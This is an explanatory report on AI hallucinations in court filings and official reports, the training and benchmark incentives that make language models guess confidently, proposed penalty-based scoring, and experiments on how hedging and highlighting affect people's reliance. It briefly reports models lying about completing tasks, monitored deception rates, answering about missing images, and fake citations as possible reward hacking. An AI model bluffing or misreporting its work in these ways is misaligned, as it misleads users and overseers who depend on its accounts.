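The courts in the last two cases said that more openness might have led to lighter penalties. A magistrate judge in Las Vegas declined to punish lawyers for nearly a dozen AI errors. *Insurance Dispute Parties Brief Need For Sanctions After Counsel's AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that their clients say they withdrew the filings and took steps to prevent a repeat, though the opposing insurer is contesting the decision. This matches the accountant experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which an apology helped when people blamed a lack of competence. People may still see an error as a lack of competence if the lawyer admits it promptly, but hiding it makes honesty the issue.

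Penalties are still uncommon. Of the 587 cases in the database involving American lawyers, about a fifth led to a professional sanction, and 158 list a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. Some of those amounts are the other side's legal fees, not fines.

Exposing these errors sometimes seems to change very little. In May 2025, a year before the body literacy notices, HHS released a report on Americans' health that cited studies nobody could find. The White House blamed formatting problems. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) presents the two episodes as part of a pattern, though Techdirt is openly hostile to the department's leadership, and people only speculated that AI had caused the earlier errors. Whatever caused them, the department evidently did not add a check that would have caught the same kind of mistake a year later.

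### Did anyone stop using the tools?

Use of AI in law has continued to grow. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at a firm for the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. An interviewee told TechNewsWorld that 79% of lawyers use AI in some form but that fewer than 20% of firms have formal policies on it. In the same week as its refund, Deloitte announced that it would make Claude available to about 470,000 employees.

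These figures measure reliance, which can rise while trust falls. An institution that keeps a tool but orders its staff to check every reference has withdrawn its institutional trust, at least for references. Newfoundland's education department did this when it promised human verification, and courts with checking rules require the same of lawyers. But a rule may not change what people do, since a lawyer can certify that citations are accurate without having opened any of the cases.

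In a case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer "simply signed his name" to a document that a colleague's office in New York had prepared, without reading the cases it cited. At least eight of the citations were false, and the judge's staff caught them. The signature was supposed to show that a qualified person had checked the work, but it only made the document look more reliable.

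Courts are also an imperfect test of the hypothesis, because the judge who receives a false citation usually didn't choose the tool and can lose trust in the people who use it rather than in the tool. About three-fifths of the American cases in Charlotin's database and 64% of Lee's British entries involve people representing themselves, often because they can't afford a lawyer. A British judge quoted by Lee urged "extreme caution" with the precedents such people cite. Someone without a lawyer who has found a genuine precedent in a library may now find it harder to persuade a judge to take it seriously.

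Mistakes by professionals have begun to attract similar concern. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an invented case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, so the prosecutor may not have meant to use a chatbot. Two judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory".

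### Who takes the blame

Courts have consistently held people responsible, including people who did not use the AI themselves. In the Nevada case, the local lawyer accepted the blame and asked the judge to penalise only him. The judge refused because six lawyers from the campaign group were also on the case and were supposed to check his citations. The judge ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the opponent's legal fees. In the Pennsylvania case, the New York lawyer responded to the court by firing a new colleague who had helped prepare the document, but the judge still examined the conduct of both lawyers who had signed it.

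Garner explains this severity by arguing that an invented case suggests the lawyer let a machine do the thinking, whereas a wrong page number suggests the lawyer was in a hurry. Judges who take this view are punishing the failure to check more than the false statement, so blaming the software doesn't help the lawyer.

AI can cause problems in official documents besides false citations, as an English criminal case shows. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on at least 25 cases in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, and the force removed the officer from frontline duty. The offender's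 four-year sentence stood. The judges objected to how the officer had produced the statement, although nobody seems to have shown that any fact in it was wrong.

Research on how the public assigns blame comes mostly from medicine. Cambridge Judge Business School describes two studies of how people react when a hospital injures a patient. In the first, participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was, and they were more likely to say they would take legal action.

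The second study compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. In one, the AI did most of the work and the doctor had a limited supervisory role. In another, the AI produced a result and the doctor reviewed it or built on it. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and used the AI's input along the way. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third case and were less likely to say they would complain. The school doesn't say how large the differences were, and people's reactions to a described injury may not predict what they would do after a real one.

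If the result applies outside medicine, it should worry institutions that rely on mandatory checking. Most of the new rules follow the second arrangement, letting an AI write first and having a person check afterwards, but people reacted more mildly to the third. A civil servant who read the research before asking a model to summarise it would be in a stronger position than one who looked up the model's references afterwards, and would probably catch more errors. But the study compared only ways of working, not visible and polished errors, so it doesn't show whether people would have blamed the hospital less for an obvious error.

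### Has the public lost trust?

Most of the documented losses are of something other than trust. Deloitte lost part of a fee, KPMG withdrew a report, West Midlands Police lost its chief constable, a court put part of a health policy on hold, and Newfoundland's government had to pay for a review. None of the accounts of these cases includes a survey of public trust before and after the errors came to light.

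Claims about public trust therefore rest on the opinions of people who commented on the cases. The head of Newfoundland's teachers' association said that teachers now had to read the plan differently, but nobody seems to have asked the teachers. The blog post about the Crown prosecutor says the case should trouble everyone, which is a view about how people ought to react. Even the Cambridge Judge studies measured blame and willingness to complain rather than trust, and a patient may blame a hospital for one injury but still trust it with the next operation.

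The effect of the AI errors would also be hard to isolate. People who disliked the health department's policy had reasons to distrust the department before anyone checked the footnotes, and the football ban was controversial before anyone knew Copilot was involved. A survey would need to compare people who had heard about the errors with similar people who had not, and ideally with a third group who had heard about an obvious mistake in the same document.

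Many readers may never learn about the errors. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned that researchers and journalists often cite reports by the largest consultancies, so false claims in one of them can spread to later work. According to InternetUA, claims from KPMG's report had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini before the firm withdrew it. Someone who now gets one of those claims from a chatbot may not know that it came from a KPMG report or that the report was withdrawn.

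## Why do language models give wrong answers in the same tone as right ones?

A language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, but readers see only the word it picks. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, a model may give no date a probability above 2% and still write "3 July" as plainly as it would write the date of Christmas. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked for Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in the autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model was guessing, which someone who asked only once would not see.

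Engineers call these plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". Developers train a model in two main stages, and both help explain why its guesses read like facts.

### Predicting likely text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to better predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Spelling, grammar and layout follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, so the model learns them well. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in only one document, such as an obituary. A model can therefore learn the format of a legal citation without learning which cases exist. Writers also tend to leave out what they don't know, so the model learns from far more flat statements than admissions of ignorance.

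Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof uses the model's probabilities to classify statements as valid or false. Suppose |*E*| of all the plausible statements on some subject are false. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as false otherwise. Half of the statements to be classified are valid ones from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are false ones picked at random.

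Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of the false statements. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it writes. Rejecting valid statements is also a sign of errors. In a well-calibrated model, statements below the cut-off make up about the same share of the output as of the training text, and there are too few valid ones to fill that share at such low probabilities. Adding the two effects gives

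error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong about 10% of such statements and δ is close to zero, the model must give wrong birthdays at least 19% of the time.

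A model that classifies statements as true or false is bound to do badly on facts that its training text never mentions. Alan Turing found a way to use the share of things that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. His method implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

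The 2025 proof extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework has no real notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 proof instead assumes that someone has already divided statements into valid ones and errors.

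Errors can have causes other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models can also repeat mistakes from their training text, which may be how *Schoolyard Games* got from a style guide into the Newfoundland plan.

Hallucination still isn't inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" to every other question would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would be a poor imitation of human writing.

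### Tuning on people's ratings

The second stage, post-training, turns the imitator into an assistant. In a common version, people choose the better of two answers to the same question. Another program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research for the claim that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and argues that reward models inherit this preference. The graders in the BCG experiment were similarly biased towards well-written wrong answers.

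Raters also can't penalise errors they don't notice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly, and raters catch 30% of wrong dates. The guess will then look right 73% of the time, so training will favour it over "I don't know" unless raters like that admission almost as much as a correct answer. If they caught every wrong date, the guess would look right only 10% of the time. Training on these ratings should therefore be good at removing visible failures but much worse at removing polished ones.

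The direct evidence on calibration comes from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The comparison used the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, not the wording of its answers, and it can't separate the effect of human ratings from the rest of the training. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) acknowledges that models trained to earn high rewards may learn to be overconfident or to lie about having completed a task.

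Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces other errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of these, which fits the idea that ratings remove the errors people can spot.

### Tests that reward a guess

Developers compare their models on public tests, called benchmarks, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An answer of "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers, where an unsure student should always guess.

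Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 4 right. The guessing model ranks higher on accuracy, 64 to 60, although it gave 36 false answers and the other model gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the ten also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

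They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough. A model that abstains when it should would score well on those few tests but fall behind on all the others.

### A penalty for being wrong

They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks and stating the new rule in each question. Under this rule, the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

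If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is positive only if *p* is greater than the target *t*, so a model scores best by being honest about whether its confidence exceeds the target. For example, a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and abstaining scores 0, so it should abstain.

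| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The paper misprints the penalty for a 0.75 confidence threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* gives the correct figure.

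Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Unless testers state the target, a model can't adjust its caution to it, and no single model would be best at every level of caution. Stating the target also lets testers run the same questions at several targets and check whether the model abstains more as the target rises.

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for public tests because the harm varies with the task and the user. An institution can match the penalty to the harm more closely. If a wrong answer does the pensions office 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the office should want answers only when the model's confidence is above about 99%.

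### Objections to the argument

Their survey of benchmarks shows only what public tests reward, and developers may reward something different in training. A company that wants its model to abstain can penalise wrong answers in training without waiting for leaderboards to change. The argument therefore depends on how much developers care about their rankings.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute wrong answers both to a model's inability to retrieve a fact and to training that rewards it for answering anyway, but don't separate the two causes by experiment. The study tries to separate them by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no true answer. The model is about equally unable to supply the answer in both cases, but the honest response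 differs.

A penalty also can't help a model that misjudges how likely it is to be right. With a target of 0.75, the pensions office's overconfident model would still answer all 100 questions and, with 70 right and 30 wrong, would score 70 − 90 = −20. However, Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' internal states contain signals about whether an answer is accurate, which training should be able to use.

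The scoring rule is also crude, as they admit. It doesn't distinguish a trivial error from a dangerous one, and it has no place for a partial answer or a question about what the user meant. They count a biography with one false sentence as an error, the same as one with twenty. Official reports are more like biographies than exam questions. A model asked for a ten-year education plan can hardly reply "I don't know", so it would have to abstain on particular claims within the text.

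Giving the model a search engine reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

### Experts have the same problem

Professional advisers also have reasons to bluff. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models an expert who cares about seeming competent and advises a policymaker. In the model, some policies have effects that nobody could predict, and only good experts can tell which ones.

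Backus and Little find that experts may not admit what they don't know, even if their answers will be checked later. Saying "I don't know" immediately reveals that the expert lacks the answer, whereas a guess may turn out to be correct. A benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining creates much the same incentive for language models to guess.

One way to encourage advisers to admit ignorance is to check afterwards whether the question could have been answered at all. Suppose a minister asks two advisers how a new tax will affect employment and later learns that nobody could have known. The adviser who gave a firm forecast failed to recognise that the question was unanswerable, while the one who said "I don't know" now looks competent. Poor advisers who expect this check may start to admit ignorance, because they can't tell which questions are unanswerable.

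This is a mathematical result about how experts would behave if they reasoned strategically, not a study of real experts. A language model also has no reputation to protect, though its training scores can play a similar role. The result suggests that developers should include unanswerable questions in training and testing, and reward models for recognising them.

### Questions about missing pictures

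OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and tested its models on the questions. In August 2025, it reported that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, its new model at the time.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives results for two later models. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time when the questions came with strict formatting instructions, and 54% when the instructions were looser.

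OpenAI attributes part of the rise to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to express doubt and which GPT-5.2 followed even though it had no chart to read. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the looser instructions. The format hardly affected GPT-5.1, whose rates were 34.3% and 34.1% under the two sets of instructions. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be strictly comparable with the later figures, since OpenAI may have changed the test between August and December.

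A model can also get worse on this test while becoming more honest in ordinary use. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses to typical requests, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations and expressing more confidence in the final answer than in the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes no missing-image result among its safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models were given tasks that required a search tool that was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention the problem.

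Benchmarks may reward a model for describing a picture it never received. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes an experiment in which outside researchers had GPT-5.1 answer visual questions without the images. It scored higher when nobody told it that the image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. The wording of a question can reveal enough for a model to answer correctly. The researchers don't dispute that models can process images, but they argue that current benchmarks can't show whether a model has used one.

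### Knowing more or abstaining more?

At least one prominent benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, now penalises wrong answers. It contains difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the penalty is 1 and the confidence target is 0.5.

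When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave partial or no answers to the other 9%.

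| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The two Claude models left about the same share of questions unanswered, so the newer one's improvement seems to come from greater knowledge rather than more abstention. When it didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than it abstained. Comparisons between models from different months are approximate because the figures come from rounded scores and an October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

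Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%, so models can learn to abstain when they lack an answer. But a low rate doesn't make a model useful. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Gemini 4 Carbon must also have given fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.2. With so few wrong answers, getting more than about two-thirds of the questions right would have put it in the top three for net score. An institution might still prefer it. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Claude would score 79 − 36 = 43 points. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it got half the questions right, unless the stricter rule led Claude to abstain more.

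Factual errors have also become rarer in more ordinary use. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1% in five fields, including law and finance, when it could search the web. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. Both results could miss convincing errors, because the first relied on an AI grader to find errors and the second used conversations where users had already noticed one.

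### What abstention costs

A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will also withhold some right answers. Suppose the pensions office replaces its model with one that is equally accurate but well calibrated. Out of 100 questions, it is 95% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of another 40, and 40% sure of the last 20. If it answered all 100, it would still get 70 right.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
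|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 62 | 18 | 20 | 8 |
| Answer if more than 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 32 |

The strictest rule prevents 28 of the 30 wrong answers but also withholds 32 of the 70 right ones. That is worthwhile if each error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the harm and good are equal. Staff would also have to find 60 answers themselves, and some might go back to a tool that always replies.

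The loss would be smaller if the model could better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested training that gives a model some credit for answering "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the amount of credit directly controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

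A model given too strong an incentive to abstain can stop learning. Reinforcement learning typically has a model attempt a question several times, then makes the better attempts more likely. If the model abstains every time, all the attempts earn the same score, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors. The "KL anchor" is a second penalty that normally keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting version.

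## How can a model express doubt so that people act on it?

When a model is unsure, it could give its best answer and state how likely that answer is to be right, rather than abstain, and let the reader decide whether to check. This helps only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong and readers treat the doubtful answers differently.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Engineers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates as it writes, from how closely its repeated answers to the same question agree, or by asking it how sure it is.

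A model's probabilities are easiest to use with multiple-choice questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D, then scaled them to add up to 1. The trivia questions had no fixed options, so they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true".

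In ordinary prose, the probability a model gives each word mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. The model may give "purchased" a low probability only because "bought" would have worked just as well, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence made of familiar phrases.

Engineers measure agreement by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. This would have exposed DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Kalai. But it takes several times as much computing, and it misses any error that a model makes every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on scoring the individual claims in an answer, calls this a blind spot because the measured uncertainty is lowest for those errors.

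Any chatbot can be asked how confident it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the researchers made a separate request after each answer, asking the model to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The rating is more text from the same model, and it tracked the model's commitment to its answer more closely than whether the answer was correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task, judging authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence either carried no information about which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so the figure was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

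For the same diagnoses, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* records the probabilities, the certainty of the wording, and the stability of the answer over repeated runs, since each signal captures something different.

### Two models that are both 80% accurate

Suppose the pensions office can choose between two perfectly calibrated models that are each right 80% of the time. The "steady" model reports 80% confidence in every answer. The "varied" model reports 95% for three-quarters of its answers and 35% for the rest.

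| Out of 400 answers | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model, 80% sure | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Varied model, 95% sure | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Varied model, 35% sure | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The steady model's figure is true, but it doesn't help staff decide what to check. If they have time to check 100 answers, they will find about 20 errors with the steady model and 65 with the varied one. To find 65 errors with the steady model, they would have to check about 325 answers.

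Doubt attached to every answer can be informative if it tends to be greater for wrong answers than for right ones. Doubt that never varies, such as the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Researchers often measure this separation with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The steady model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the varied model's is 0.85.

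A model's confidence can also be informative but badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis and then tried to resolve them. On the 87 valid problems that were still open, it gave itself a 62% chance on average but solved only nine, or 10%. Its estimates still helped rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved three of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, and three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%. A mathematician would have saved time by using the estimates to decide where to start, but would have expected far too many solutions if they took the percentages literally.

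An office that keeps records can correct inflated percentages, for example by learning that answers marked "85%" are right only about three times in eight. Records would not help it tell which of the steady model's answers are more likely to be right.

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had the same model answer questions about financial documents. It gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or above, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better on the same questions. It was right 95% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 or more, and 65%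 when it stated between 80 and 89.

Sánchez used only 41 questions, each asked three times, and later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the overconfidence may be smaller than it looks. Still, an office would be wise to test a model's confidence on the kind of work the office does, and not to assume that the best or latest model judges itself best. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

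Current models also need to get much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the portrait test, the best model was on average 12.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 42 points for the varied model in the example.

### What readers take from an explanation

Even an informative measure of a model's confidence can't help readers if the model's answers don't convey it. Steyvers and colleagues showed Americans a model's answers with its usual explanations, but without the confidence figures, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal figures distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUCs of about 0.6, only a little better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

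Other participants saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations ranged from about 100 words to only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length, like polish, therefore makes an answer more convincing whether or not it is right.

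The researchers then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, so no participant used a model that always matched its words to its confidence.

Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they knew when to doubt the model but not what the right answer was. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A clerk who can check the answer in the pension records is in a much better position to act on a warning.

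Small differences in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few writers would expect "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" to differ by 16 points. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models' hedging words are common but don't reliably track how certain the model is. Percentages would be more precise, but it isn't clear that people use them better. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a research review, found no study that directly compared the effects of words and numbers.

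### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedging changes what people do. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these eight answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four were wrong.

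One group saw the answers without hedging. For two other groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| | No AI | AI without doubt | General doubt | First-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
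| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. The effects of general doubt were smaller and could have been due to chance. People in the first-person group were also more likely to say they had searched the internet when an answer was hedged (34% against 23%), so at least some of them acted on the warning.

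The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues had assigned the doubt at random, so it appeared with right answers as often as with wrong ones. It helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people usually do better when they rely less on such a poor source, and those without any AI did best.

Random hedging would do harm with a more accurate tool. In the first-person group, hedging a wrong answer raised people's accuracy by about 8 points, and hedging a right one lowered it by 3 or 4. If those rough figures held for other tools, random hedging would help only when the tool is right less than about 70% of the time. So developers of better models can't use this experiment to justify hedging every answer.

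### Marking the doubtful parts

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful, but highlighting can if it marks the right parts. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to finish three short programs, starting from flawed code written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the parts Codex had given a low probability, and once with highlights on the parts programmers were most likely to change.

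One of the programs had to convert numbers to base 7, and Codex's version added an unwanted 0 to every result. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "if", while the likely-edit highlights marked only the 0.

| | No highlights | Low-probability highlights | Likely-edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
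| Tests the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted code that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers finished significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with low-probability ones, though the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. The likely-edit highlights were almost an answer key, because the researchers had based them on how other programmers repaired the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet.

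Even good highlights can lead programmers to stop checking too soon. In one task, deleting the highlighted 0 made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one rare case. Three of the nine programmers who had highlights marking likely edits missed that case. A similar proportion missed it without the highlights, but these three submitted their code sooner.

A newer experiment with medical questions gave more discouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people answers by GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty figure for the whole answer, another saw a figure for each step of the reasoning, a third saw red shading on the less probable words, and a fourth saw no sign of uncertainty.

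The red shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, the opposite of what a warning should do. Figures for each step didn't change agreement, but people who saw them were less likely to open the linked sources (32% against 56%) or search the web (25% against 34%). They may have felt that the answer had already been checked. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty figures, so the experiment tests the signals models produce now, which are often overconfident.

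*SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume someone has checked whatever isn't highlighted. The results from Kim and colleagues show no sign of a similar effect for hedging. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people in the general-doubt group answered correctly 33% of the time, the same as the group that never saw any doubt.

### Leaving doubtful claims out

Some users would prefer not to see doubtful claims at all. In the highlighting experiment, a few programmers wondered why the AI pointed out its mistakes instead of removing them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this preference on 148 IBM employees, who played journalists working from biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong.

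The researchers highlighted the false facts for some participants and the true ones for others. They replaced the false facts with "[..]" for a third group and made them vague enough to be true for a fourth, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, with a link to Wikipedia if they wanted to check.

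| What participants saw | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked biography | 3.22 | 78% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing false facts or making them vague led to significantly more trust and better judgements than highlighting them. Highlighting did surprisingly badly, given that the highlights were accurate. Fewer people who saw the highlights opened Wikipedia (37%, against 58% of those who saw the unmarked biography), but that difference could be due to chance.

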